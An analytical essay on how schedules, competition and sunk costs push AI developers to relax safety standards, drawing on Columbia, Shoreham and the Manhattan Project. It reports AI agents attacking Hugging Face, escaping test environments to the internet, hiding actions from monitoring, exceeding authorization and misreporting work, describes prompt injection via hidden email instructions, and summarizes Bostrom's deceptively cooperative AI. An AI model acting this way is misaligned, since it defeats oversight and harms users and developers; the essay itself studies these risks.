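In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The new version allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm. To lower its requirements, OpenAI must first confirm that the situation has really changed, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the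 overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had pledged to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also built the new policy around published risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which give outsiders more to check.

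Both revisions look like drift under the proposed test. Each loosens a commitment, and the stated reason is what competitors might do rather than a discovery that the models are safer than expected.

But the test does not fully separate safety information from competition. If a competitor has already released a model that helps people make biological weapons, that release is relevant to safety because it reduces what another company can achieve by holding back. However, every developer can use this argument, and if each one relaxes its rules because the others might, all of them can end up with weaker safeguards than any of them wanted.

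OpenAI and Anthropic published their revisions and defended them, whereas NASA's engineers did not notice how far their standard had moved. The companies' revisions are closer to a deliberate choice under competitive pressure. Normalization could still follow if staff and critics compare the next version only with the current one. Comparing each new version with the first one, from 2023, would guard against that.

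Two revisions are also too few to establish a pattern, especially since these two are well known because they loosened the rules. OpenAI tightened its release rules after the attack on Hugging Face, which counts as learning on the proposed test. But under the drift explanation, a company would also tighten its rules after something had visibly gone wrong. A company that raised its standards because of a worrying test result, before any harm occurred, would be stronger evidence of learning.

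Timing could also help explain why a company relaxed a safety limit. A company that does so long before any of its models approaches the limit may have changed its mind about the science. Drift or calculation is more likely if a model was about to cross it.

### Prompt injection as a case in progress

The security researcher Johann Rehberger believes that AI companies are already normalizing a known fault called prompt injection. An AI model receives its instructions as text, and it can't reliably distinguish them from text written by strangers, such as the emails and web pages it reads. An attacker can send someone an email containing a hidden instruction to forward private messages, and the person's AI assistant may follow it.

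Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes Rehberger's December 2025 argument that companies let models act on text an attacker could have written, and relax over time because nothing usually goes wrong. Some stop having a person check what the model does. Rehberger writes that companies "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

The fault still exists. *AI Security Policy* (ekr, July 2026 draft) says that nobody knows how to completely secure AI systems that act on a user's behalf.

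A record without serious attacks is even weaker evidence of safety than the O-rings' record was, because attackers, unlike the weather in January 1986, choose their targets and timing. They may ignore AI assistants that can reach little of value, then become interested once companies connect the assistants to bank accounts and company files. The failure rate can then jump even though the model hasn't changed.

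This case fits Vaughan's description better than the revised frameworks do. Security engineers have long held that a program should not follow instructions from untrusted sources, and companies depart further from that rule each time they give an assistant another permission, usually without announcing a change of standard. But Rehberger argues this without counting how often companies have removed human checks. Some companies may also have weighed the danger and accepted it, as banks accept some card fraud because preventing all of it would make cards too inconvenient to use. Banks, though, can measure their fraud losses every month. Willison worries that nobody will care about prompt injection unless a headline-grabbing attack does real economic harm.

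## How launch schedules shift the burden of proof

A release date can make it harder to act on a doubt, even for people who don't see the risk as normal. Once a company sets the date, customers plan around the new model, the finance department counts on its revenue, and the team working on the next model waits for the computers this one is using. These commitments create institutional momentum, the tendency of a plan to continue because dates, budgets and other people's work depend on it.

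By the week before a launch, managers can list what a month's delay would cost and who would be angry about it, but people still disagree about how likely the model is to cause harm. Managers who would earlier have asked the launch team to show that the model was safe may now ask the objector to show that it is dangerous, perhaps without noticing the change.

In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that organizations resist changing course partly because they depend on settled routines, which are slow to change. Organizations need these routines to deliver consistently and to account for how they did it, and they survive partly because others can rely on them to do both. Some of this inertia is useful, since a company that dropped its plans overnight would be hard to do business with.

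The historian Thomas Hughes described a similar tendency, which he called technological momentum, in *Networks of Power* (1983), his history of electric power. Successful systems become harder to change as people invest in factories and careers, as The Society Pages explains. But *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) points out that in his account a technology does not drive itself, so people can still stop it. Both theories cover whole organizations or industries over many years, so they apply only loosely to a single launch.

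### What happens when the tests are unclear

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a company develops 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous. Careful testing gives a clear and correct answer for half the models and no clear answer for the rest. Rushed testing gives a clear answer for only a fifth.

| What the company does if tests are unclear | Testing | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
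|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the model | Careful | 5 | 0 |
| Releases the model | Rushed | 8 | 0 |
| Holds the model back | Careful | 0 | 45 |
| Holds the model back | Rushed | 0 | 72 |

When the launch team has to prove that a model is safe, rushed tests hold back more models that are in fact safe, so the people who most want to launch also have a reason to want good tests. They lose that reason when objectors have to prove danger, because rushing the tests then never delays a launch.

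But holding back 45 safe models to stop five dangerous ones wouldn't be worthwhile if the worst the dangerous ones could do was give silly answers. It makes more sense when a single dangerous model could do enormous harm. A real company could also keep testing the unclear cases, and some of its clear test results would be wrong.

### The date for the space station

When NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, it was working toward a fixed launch date of February 19, 2004. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traces the date to 2001, when the International Space Station was $4 billion over budget. The White House would pay for only a reduced version, and NASA had to show it could keep to a budget and schedule before it could hope for more. The last American step in the reduced plan was to launch a connecting module called Node 2, and planners worked out that a shuttle could carry it up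 on that date.

The date was realistic when NASA adopted it, and managers assumed they could move it if they had to. But meeting it soon became a test of the agency's credibility. Sean O'Keefe had presented the cost-cutting plan to Congress as a White House budget official before he became the head of NASA. Program managers briefed him every month, and typically more than half of their slides dealt with the time left before Node 2. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the launch. One employee told the Board that February 19 "just seemed like an arbitrary date."

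Before NASA began assembling the space station, it could fly another mission first if one shuttle wasn't ready. Station assembly flights had to go in order, so a delay to one delayed the rest. By late summer 2002, NASA needed to launch ten flights in less than 16 months. Even if each had a 90% chance of leaving on time, the chance that all ten would was only about 35%. Managers scheduled work over the holidays, planned a third shift and reduced some of the testing. In December they estimated that Node 2 would be one to two months late, but they kept the target.

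Admiral Harold Gehman, who chaired the Board, said every manager denied there was any schedule pressure, while the workers all said there was a lot (Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). The Board believed the workers. The managers may have been sincere, since someone who asks for a few spare days doesn't always see what others give up to provide them.

In October 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off a shuttle's fuel tank during launch and dented one of the boosters. NASA had classified every earlier loss it knew of from that part of the tank as an "in-flight anomaly", which meant someone had to fix the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. This time managers assigned an "action" instead, which required an explanation but let the shuttle keep flying, so the people who wanted to fly didn't have to prove anything first. Managers then let the deadline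 for the explanation slip until after the next two flights. The first of those flights had to bring home a station crew who were close to their 180-day limit, and a long delay would also have made NASA miss the launch date for the station's Node 2 module.

The second of the two flights was Columbia's.

### Three requests for photographs

Columbia took off on January 16, 2003, on a science mission that did not involve the station. Foam from the same part of the tank hit its left wing about 82 seconds later. Engineers spotted the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of it, so they wanted the US military to photograph the wing in orbit.

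The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found three separate requests for pictures. The analysts who had studied the film made one to Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager. A manager at a contractor asked another NASA manager, Lambert Austin, what it would take to get pictures. The engineers assessing the damage chose Rodney Rocha to pursue the matter, and he emailed his own managers: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

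Hale and Austin both contacted the Defense Department. When Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, heard about this on January 22, she asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for the pictures. They said they didn't, and she never asked the engineers who were assessing the damage. NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it.

A manager at the contractor told the engineers that NASA would seek pictures only if they had a "mandatory need". When the Board later asked what that meant, most of them shrugged. They had to show that the damage was bad before they could get the pictures they needed to assess it. The Challenger engineers had faced a similar demand 17 years earlier, when they had to prove that the launch was unsafe but had too little cold-weather data to do so.

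Rocha wrote an email that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and mentioned NASA's safety posters, which read, "If it's not safe, say so". He printed the email and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he didn't want to go over his managers' heads.

Without pictures, the engineers had to rely on a computer tool that NASA had validated only for much smaller debris. The tool predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted this because the tool had overestimated damage in tests with small objects. They concluded that their analysis, which they stressed was uncertain, did not show a threat to the flight. At the management meeting on January 24, managers turned this into a finding that there was no safety issue. The engineers had only poor evidence to work with, and managers treated their failure to prove danger as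 proof of safety. The official minutes left out the foam strike.

Ham was mostly interested in what the strike meant for the next flight, which she was helping to manage. If NASA's reasons for flying with foam loss turned out to be bad, that flight would have to wait, and Node 2 might slip too. On January 21 she looked up those reasons and wrote to her boss that they were "lousy then" and still were. Seven people were still in orbit, but she treated the weak reasoning as a problem for the next launch.

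Managers also refused for reasons other than the schedule. In 1988, after debris hit the shuttle Atlantis, mission control immediately had the crew inspect the damage with a camera. By 2003, shuttles had landed safely after foam strikes for another 14 years, so managers had more reason to consider the strikes routine. Ham also thought that nothing could be done for Columbia even if pictures showed serious damage. NASA later concluded, in an analysis for the Board, that a rescue by Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible if managers had learned of the damage early.

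The Board says only that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam. It is much clearer that the managers made the engineers prove they needed pictures.

### A project that outlived its reason

Some programs continue after their original reason is gone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of that year Germany had clearly given up on a bomb, and Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed. The scientists who stayed tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

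Rotblat recalled in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985) that the reason his colleagues gave most often for staying was curiosity. They wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most of his colleagues had no moral qualms and were happy to let others decide.

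At Los Alamos, only scientists who left had to explain their choice. The intelligence chief had a thick file that accused Rotblat of planning to pass the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat easily showed that much of it was invented, and the chief admitted it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. The official story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland, so his colleagues did not hear his argument while it could have influenced them.

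Momentum only partly explains why the Manhattan Project continued after Germany's defeat. The war against Japan gave the project a new purpose, and Groves had never seen Germany as the only reason for it. But most of the scientists did not stop to decide whether the new purpose was good enough. Staff who join an AI company to get ahead of a less careful competitor could also have to decide whether their work was still justified if that competitor fell behind.

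In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI project that has become hard to stop. For years, critics have predicted disasters that never came. There have been accidents, for instance with driverless cars, but smarter systems have had fewer. Large industries depend on further progress, and leading scientists have built their careers on it. After decades of work, nobody will stop when success seems close. The developers follow some safety procedures that make them look responsible without slowing them down much. Their new system behaves perfectly in a closed test environment, so they release it. But the system had cooperated only because it was still weak, and it no longer needs to cooperate.

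In Bostrom's thought experiment, critics must prove that the next system will differ from all the earlier ones, and every available fact seems to count against them. Real events have so far been less favorable to developers. AI agents misbehaved openly in 2026, and companies responded by pausing some of their work. Bostrom's warning applies better to a system capable enough to hide its intentions until after release.

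### Release dates at OpenAI

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests to meet a launch date that May. According to the Post, staff had about a week to test for catastrophic risks, and the company sent out invitations to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The early invitations suggest that nobody expected a failed test, but they don't prove that OpenAI would have launched the model despite one. OpenAI has since loosened some of its release rules and tightened others, so the episode is weak evidence of how it tests models now.

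In a more recent case, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives about the weak monitoring during tests. According to the employees, the executives answered that the tests had to go fast to meet the release dates, and OpenAI added no security measures. The House Democrats cited these warnings in their letter to OpenAI. The New York Times, which had seen messages describing the warnings, broke the story in September 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprints the beginning of the article, and DT Next carries a longer version.

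The two employees objected to how OpenAI ran its tests, not to the public release of a finished model. In their account, the release date already influenced how closely the company monitored its models during testing. This affects the burden of proof because monitoring produces much of the evidence an objector would need. Like the Columbia engineers, they were asking for a better view of a problem they could not yet measure.

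OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that the company was committed to safety and took all such reports seriously. He said it had internal channels for raising safety issues, had slowed some of its AI development, and was strengthening security in research and testing. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security.

The article doesn't show that the monitoring the employees wanted would have prevented the later attack on Hugging Face, though the attack makes their warnings look prescient. It also doesn't quote the executives' replies in full, so the executives may have given other reasons.

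Complaints that OpenAI put competition ahead of security date from before ChatGPT came out in 2022. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* relays an NDTV report that staff had warned managers and the board by then. Those warnings were about protecting the company's code, and the report doesn't connect them to a launch date.

### Why some launches slip anyway

Companies do sometimes postpone a release despite the schedule. OpenAI called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of security concerns that its own researchers had raised, as DT Next also reports. By then the researchers hardly needed to prove that such models could be dangerous, because OpenAI had admitted the week before that its latest model had broken through new safeguards and reached the internet, and it had paused training of its most advanced models. Releasing the model had also become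 riskier for the company, with the press and lawmakers watching, and customers could keep using the earlier Astra.

Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run until January is harder to explain this way, since Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. But the company decided this before training began, when customers had no finished model to wait for. A delay is usually least disruptive at that stage.

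In July 2025, OpenAI postponed another model about a week before its planned release. Anyone would be able to download this one and run it on their own computers. Altman said the company needed more time for safety tests and could not take the model back once it was out. He did not claim that anyone had found it dangerous, so in this case uncertainty was enough to delay the release. OpenAI was giving the model away, so little revenue depended on the date. The model came out in August.

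NASA did sometimes delay launches. It grounded every shuttle in the summer of 2002 after finding cracks in the engines' flow liners, even though this used up time it needed for Node 2. A crack in metal is easier to agree on than the possible effects of a foam strike. NASA had also postponed Columbia's science mission many times before January 2003 to give other flights priority. But in August 2002 managers decided to refit Columbia for a station flight right after that mission, so further delays could also threaten the Node 2 date.

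In most of these cases, either the danger was already visible or the delay was fairly cheap. None shows what a company would do about a danger its staff suspected but couldn't demonstrate, just before a launch worth billions. The public also hears mostly about delays to launches it already knew about. Companies may often postpone a launch because of a tester's doubts before telling anyone outside about it, and counting those cases would make schedules look less powerful than the famous accidents suggest.

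The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered deadlines an important management tool, but it recommended that NASA managers regularly review their deadlines to make sure they recognized and accepted any extra risk taken to meet the schedule. Before setting a launch date, an AI company could go further and decide which test results would postpone the launch, while nobody's plans depend on the answer.

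## Sunk costs and escalation in large AI training runs

Money that a company has already spent can keep a project going even when nobody has set a launch date. By the time testers can examine a finished AI model, the company has paid for the training run. That money is gone whether the company releases the model or deletes it, so it shouldn't affect what the company does next. Economists call this a sunk cost. But people sometimes put more into a failing course of action because of what they have already put in, which psychologists call escalation of commitment.

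### The investment game and the theater tickets

The psychologist Barry Staw tested this on 240 business students in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Each student played the financial vice president of a struggling company. Half of them chose which of its two divisions would get $10 million in research money, and the other half were told that someone else had already chosen. All the students then learned how the funded division had done over the next five years, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. The table shows how much of the $20 million went, on average, to the division funded first.

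| Who made the first decision | Division then did well | Division then did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The student | $9.2 million | $13.1 million |
| Someone else | $8.4 million | $9.4 million |

In Staw's experiment, students gave the most money to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. The division needed money just as much when someone else had chosen it, so need doesn't explain the difference. Staw thought the students were trying to justify their first decision. If he is right, the executive who approved an AI model's training is probably a worse judge of disappointing results than someone who had no part in the decision.

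For *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer had a university theater charge 60 season-ticket buyers either the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8, chosen at random, for the same ten plays. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price went to 4.1 of the five plays on average, and those with either discount went to about 3.3. There was no reliable difference in the second half, so the effect of the price wore off within months.

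They also asked people to imagine running an airline company that had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on developing a plane that radar couldn't detect. A competitor had just started selling a better and cheaper one. Eighty-five percent said they would spend the last million on finishing the plane. When the question didn't mention the earlier spending, 17% said they would put a million dollars into such a plane.

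This question doesn't separate money spent from progress, because the people who heard that the company had spent 90% of the money also heard that the project was 90% complete. Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied the two separately in 1993 and found that being close to the end mattered, while the money spent made little difference. People who want to finish things may behave much like people who hate waste, but they would be most reluctant to stop an AI training run in its last weeks, whatever it had cost.

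### How well the effect holds up

In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), Dustin Sleesman and colleagues pooled more than three decades of research on escalation and found that people were more likely to persist when they had already spent more, when they were personally responsible for the earlier decision, and when the project was nearly finished. Many of the studies asked students to imagine a business decision, so the findings are better evidence of how people answer such questions than of what executives do with real budgets.

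A large replication project led by Richard Klein (2014) asked more than 6,000 people to imagine having a ticket to a football game on a freezing day and to rate how likely they were to go. Those who imagined having paid for the ticket were more willing to go than those who imagined getting it free, a real but small difference of about 0.3 of a standard deviation.

The sunk cost effect has often failed to appear when people use their own money. Nava Ashraf, James Berry and Jesse Shapiro sold a water disinfectant door to door to around 1,000 households in Zambia, and gave some buyers a surprise discount after they had agreed to a price. *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?* (2010) reports that people who ended up paying more were no more likely to use the disinfectant. Daniel Friedman and colleagues (2007) had players search for treasure on virtual islands that cost different amounts to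 visit. The players stayed only slightly longer on the expensive islands, and did not do so consistently.

Researchers also disagree about whether sunk costs sway professionals. In 1995 Staw and Ha Hoang found that American basketball teams gave more playing time to players they had picked early in the draft, even after accounting for how well they played. Twenty years later, Daniel Leeds, Michael Leeds and Akira Motomura adjusted for injuries and compared players picked just before and just after important cutoffs. They found that the earlier picks got no extra playing time.

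The evidence for personal responsibility is somewhat stronger. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput found in 1997 that California banks wrote off more bad loans after their senior managers left. New managers have no reason to defend their predecessors' loans, though they also have a selfish reason to record the losses early and blame someone else.

### The Shoreham nuclear plant

In 1993, Jerry Ross and Barry Staw published the best-known case study of escalation, about the Shoreham nuclear power plant in New York. When the Long Island Lighting Company announced the plant in 1966, it estimated the cost at about $75 million. The plant eventually cost more than $5 billion, about 70 times the estimate, and never sold any electricity.

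At first the company had ordinary business reasons to build, since it expected demand for power to grow and nuclear plants looked cheap. As costs rose and the schedule slipped, its managers kept predicting that the plant would soon be finished, and they found it harder to admit they had been wrong. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 then led regulators to require evacuation plans. In 1983 the local county concluded that it could not evacuate people safely and refused to take part in a plan.

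By then the company had spent so much on Shoreham that it might not have survived writing the plant off. A utility could usually charge customers for a plant only once it was running. In 1989 the company agreed to sell the finished plant to the state for one dollar in return for permission to raise its electricity rates.

Ross and Staw concluded that different forces kept the project going at different times. Self-justification fits the middle years best. In the last years, the managers no longer needed a psychological reason to continue, because stopping could have bankrupted them. They gave up the plant after the state offered a way to stop without going bankrupt, not after someone pointed out their bias.

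One plant can't show how often this happens, and Ross and Staw picked Shoreham because it had gone so badly. The costs of many nuclear plants rose steeply in those years, and plenty of them eventually produced electricity.

### Good reasons to continue

The economists Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that people are often right to take past spending into account.

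Whether past spending is a reason to continue depends on what you learned from it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a contract is in a cabinet with ten drawers, and it is equally likely to be in any of them. The first drawer you open has a 5% chance of containing it. If the first nine are empty, the tenth has a 9% chance, so it is more worth opening than the first was. But the chance that the contract is in the cabinet at all has fallen from 50% to 9%.

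Reputation is another reason to continue, because suppliers and employees are more willing to commit themselves to a company that usually finishes what it starts. A manager can also gain by persisting with a bad project, even if it harms the company, because cancelling it would show everyone that approving it had been a mistake.

Stopping can also be harder to undo than continuing. A company that breaks up a team and gives away its computers can't easily restart the project if the outlook improves, so it can be worth spending a little more to keep that option open. A company that has spent most of its budget may also have too little left to start another project.

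All these reasons can apply to an AI company. When one of them does, an outsider who sees the company continue after bad news can't tell whether its managers have fallen for a fallacy.

### Why a finished model is harder to stop

Sunk costs can make a release more likely even if nobody at the company is biased. Suppose a model costs 1,000 to train and 50 to release, and should earn 1,500, all in millions of dollars. Let $H$ be the harm the company expects from releasing it, in the same units, counting only harm the company cares about or has to pay for.

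Before training, the company stands to gain $1{,}500-1{,}000-50=450$, so it should go ahead only if $H$ is below 450. Once it has trained the model, the 1,000 is gone either way. Releasing now brings in $1{,}500-50=1{,}450$, and this beats deleting the model as long as $H$ is below 1,450. If the company has spent $S$ on training so far and would have to spend the rest to finish, it should continue when

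$$H < 1{,}500-50-(1{,}000-S)=450+S.$$

| Spent on training so far | Highest expected harm at which continuing still pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 450 |
| 250 | 700 |
| 500 | 950 |
| 1,000 | 1,450 |

Every million the company spends on training raises the expected harm it will accept by a million. Suppose a disaster would cost it 9,000 million. Before training, it should go ahead only if it puts the chance of disaster below 5%, but after training it will release the model even if it puts the chance as high as 16%. A tester who puts the chance at 10% could have stopped the project before training. If the company considers only its own interests, the same tester has no case against release afterward, even though neither the estimate nor the model's danger has changed.

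A warning is therefore worth more early in training. OpenAI partly accepts this in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026. The company believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever earns it high scores. But a check during training only helps if testers can already see the danger, and some abilities may not appear until late.

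The limit of 450 also applies only if the company will release the model however it turns out. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the model is harmless and a 20% chance that it would cause 3,000 in harm. The expected harm is 600, so a company that would release it regardless would lose 150 on average and shouldn't start. But if reliable tests will show whether the model is harmful, and the company will delete it if it is, then the company earns $0.8\times1{,}450-1{,}000=160$ on average by training it. The ability to stop is therefore worth 310 to the company itself, but that value disappears if everyone knows that the company never stops.

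### When repair is cheap

A company with a faulty model usually has options besides releasing or deleting it, such as repairing it. Suppose the repair would cost 200, the delay would lose another 300 in sales, and the repaired model would carry none of the expected harm, $H$. The repaired model is then worth $1{,}450-500=950$. Releasing the faulty one now is worth $1{,}450-H$, which is more than 950 only when $H$ is below 500.

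The option to repair the model lowers the limit on expected harm below which the company would release it from 1,450 almost to 450, the limit that applied before training. If the company instead had to train a new model from scratch for 1,000, with the same delay, it would release the faulty one at any expected harm below 1,300. If a repair removed only half the harm, the limit would be 1,000.

Now suppose that deleting the model would feel to the managers like wasting the training money, as if it cost them an extra 300. This bias would lead them to release the model at any expected harm up to 1,750, which is a mistake when the expected harm is above 1,450. Below 1,450, unbiased managers would release it too, so we can't tell from most releases over staff doubts whether the bias exists.

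The sunk-cost bias also doesn't affect the choice between releasing a model and repairing it, because both options use the trained model. If a company refuses a cheap repair, its managers are probably worried about the delay or think the fault is small. Making repairs quicker would help much more than telling them about the sunk-cost fallacy.

### What a training run costs

AI companies rarely publish the cost of a training run, so most figures are outside estimates. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), by Ben Cottier and colleagues, estimates that the hardware and energy for OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $40 million. It found that such costs had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI had spent about $490 million on training Grok 4. The Chinese company DeepSeek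 put the final run for its V3 model at only $5.6 million, but that figure excludes earlier research and failed experiments.

OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on its largest training run so far, with more than 100,000 specialized chips (GPUs), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Running 100,000 chips for three months at $3 per chip per hour would cost about $650 million. The length and the hourly price are guesses, so the real figure could easily be half or twice that.

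Much of what a company pays for remains usable after a training run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware used for GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million to buy, 20 times the cost of the run, because most of the hardware's working life still remained after the run. They also found that, for a handful of leading models, staff salaries and equity made up 29% to 49% of the full development cost, and energy only 2% to 6%.

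| What the company paid for | What is left if it drops the model |
|---|---|
| Electricity and rented computer time | Nothing |
| Chips it owns | The chips, a little older and worth less |
| Staff time | What the staff learned |
| Data, practice tasks and software | Nearly all of it |
| The base model | All of it, unless the fault is in the base model |

The base model matters most here. Developers first train this model to predict huge amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning and other methods to turn it into a useful product. If a fault comes from the later stages, they can return to the base model and repeat only those stages. They can't rely on this fix if the fault is in the base model itself, or if they don't know where it came from.

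Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent most of its research computing in 2024 on experiments rather than on the final runs for its released models. Much of the return on that spending is knowledge, which the company keeps even if it deletes a particular model. The Shoreham nuclear plant had almost no such lasting value, since a reactor that can't run has no other use.

### The pause in August

OpenAI stopped or delayed training several times in 2026, which appears at first to contradict the idea that companies can't abandon what they have paid for. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company was also delaying its largest planned reinforcement-learning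 run while it ran smaller tests.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company restarted the paused training run on August 28, once new security requirements were in place. The run was for future versions of Astra, so pausing it did not stop OpenAI from releasing the first version on September 3. It's not clear how far the run had gone before the pause, because OpenAI called it "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" it. If the run had barely begun, the sunk cost was small.

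OpenAI never proposed abandoning Astra. When it first slowed the work in early August, it said it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). A pause preserves what the company has already paid for. The main losses are idle equipment and time. At $3 per chip per hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks would waste about $100 million, but some of OpenAI's chips stayed in use because it continued some training and prioritized safety work.

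Escalation means persisting with a failing course of action, and Astra was not failing as a business. A skeptic could still see the pause as escalation, because OpenAI responded to a serious failure by spending more on the same project. Its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covered. But paying extra to make a valuable project safer makes business sense, provided that the safeguards work.

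### The pause in September

The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. After 11 days, on October 1, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and let its staff use its frontier models again, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company did not announce this until October 23.

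During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and used them to escape their test environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed those flaws and cut off internet access before it resumed training. This security work gives the pause a clearer purpose than waiting for news coverage to fade.

Outsiders have only partly checked the result. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected the safeguards on its released products, but they had not verified the patches.

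Eleven days is short compared with a training run that may take months. Neither this pause nor the one in August shows what OpenAI would do if making its systems safe took a year.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test, because OpenAI had finished the model and planned to launch it in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what work it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also quotes Jain on a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models, but an agent that tries harder to get around obstacles may also be more likely to get around those its developers set deliberately.

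OpenAI reportedly chose to repair the model rather than release it, and kept the base model for further training. It therefore gave up the later stages of training and the launch preparations, but kept the most expensive part of its investment.

Seven weeks later, on November 17, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. By OpenAI's own figures, it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). It probably uses the same base model, since it followed so quickly, but OpenAI could have had another one in progress. The figures compare it with GPT-6 rather than GPT-6.1, so they don't show whether the repair made the model lazier.

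If GPT-6.2 is the repaired version, the repair was fairly cheap. OpenAI could sell the earlier Astra in the meantime, and its investors do not seem to have lost confidence. The company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when the new version came out, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The quick release doesn't prove that the fault is gone, because a company under pressure could call a model repaired once it passed the tests that the previous version had failed.

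These decisions refute the crude version of escalation, in which a company that has spent enough money can no longer stop. They don't refute the version Staw tested, because OpenAI never had to choose between releasing a dangerous model and losing everything it had spent on one. It would have faced that choice only if the fault had been in the base model or had come back after every attempt to train it away. The three decisions fit the arithmetic well, since OpenAI could reuse most of what it had paid for.

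### Dropping a model and stopping the work

Meta has come closer to writing off a whole model. In April 2025 it announced Behemoth, a very large model still in training. Press reports over the next few months said that its results had disappointed the company's staff, and that work on it had stopped after Meta set up a new AI laboratory under Alexandr Wang, an outside hire. Meta never released it. As with the California banks, the new people in charge had not made the original investment. But a company gives up little future income when it drops a poor product like Behemoth, and would find it much harder to abandon a dangerous model that works extremely well.

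Reuse makes it easier to drop a single model but harder to stop developing AI altogether. A company's chips, data and research staff keep their value only if somebody uses them to train or run models. If OpenAI stopped training frontier models for good, it would lose most of the value it preserves when it shelves one version and starts on the next. In that respect the whole business resembles Shoreham more than any one model does. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in the summer of 2026, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that "neither is stopping".

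## Whether organizations knowingly accept risks that could destroy them

The best reason to doubt that companies knowingly release dangerous systems is that executives should fear dying far more than wasting a billion-dollar training run. If a model ruined its developer, they would lose their jobs, their reputations and much of their wealth. If it killed everyone, they and their families would die too. So when a company releases a system despite its staff's doubts, the people in charge must think those doubts are wrong. Carlsmith's inequality seems to support this conclusion, because the highest acceptable $p$ falls to zero as the loss $L$ grows without limit.

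But the argument treats a company's failure and its managers' deaths as the same kind of loss, though people accept the risk of each for different reasons.

### Gambling with other people's losses

Shareholders in a company with limited liability can lose only what they invested. If the company does more damage than it can pay for, victims or taxpayers bear the rest. Owners therefore have a reason to take gambles when they would keep the gains but others would bear the worst losses, which economists call risk shifting. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling described how shareholders can do this to lenders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell analyzed the same problem for accident victims.

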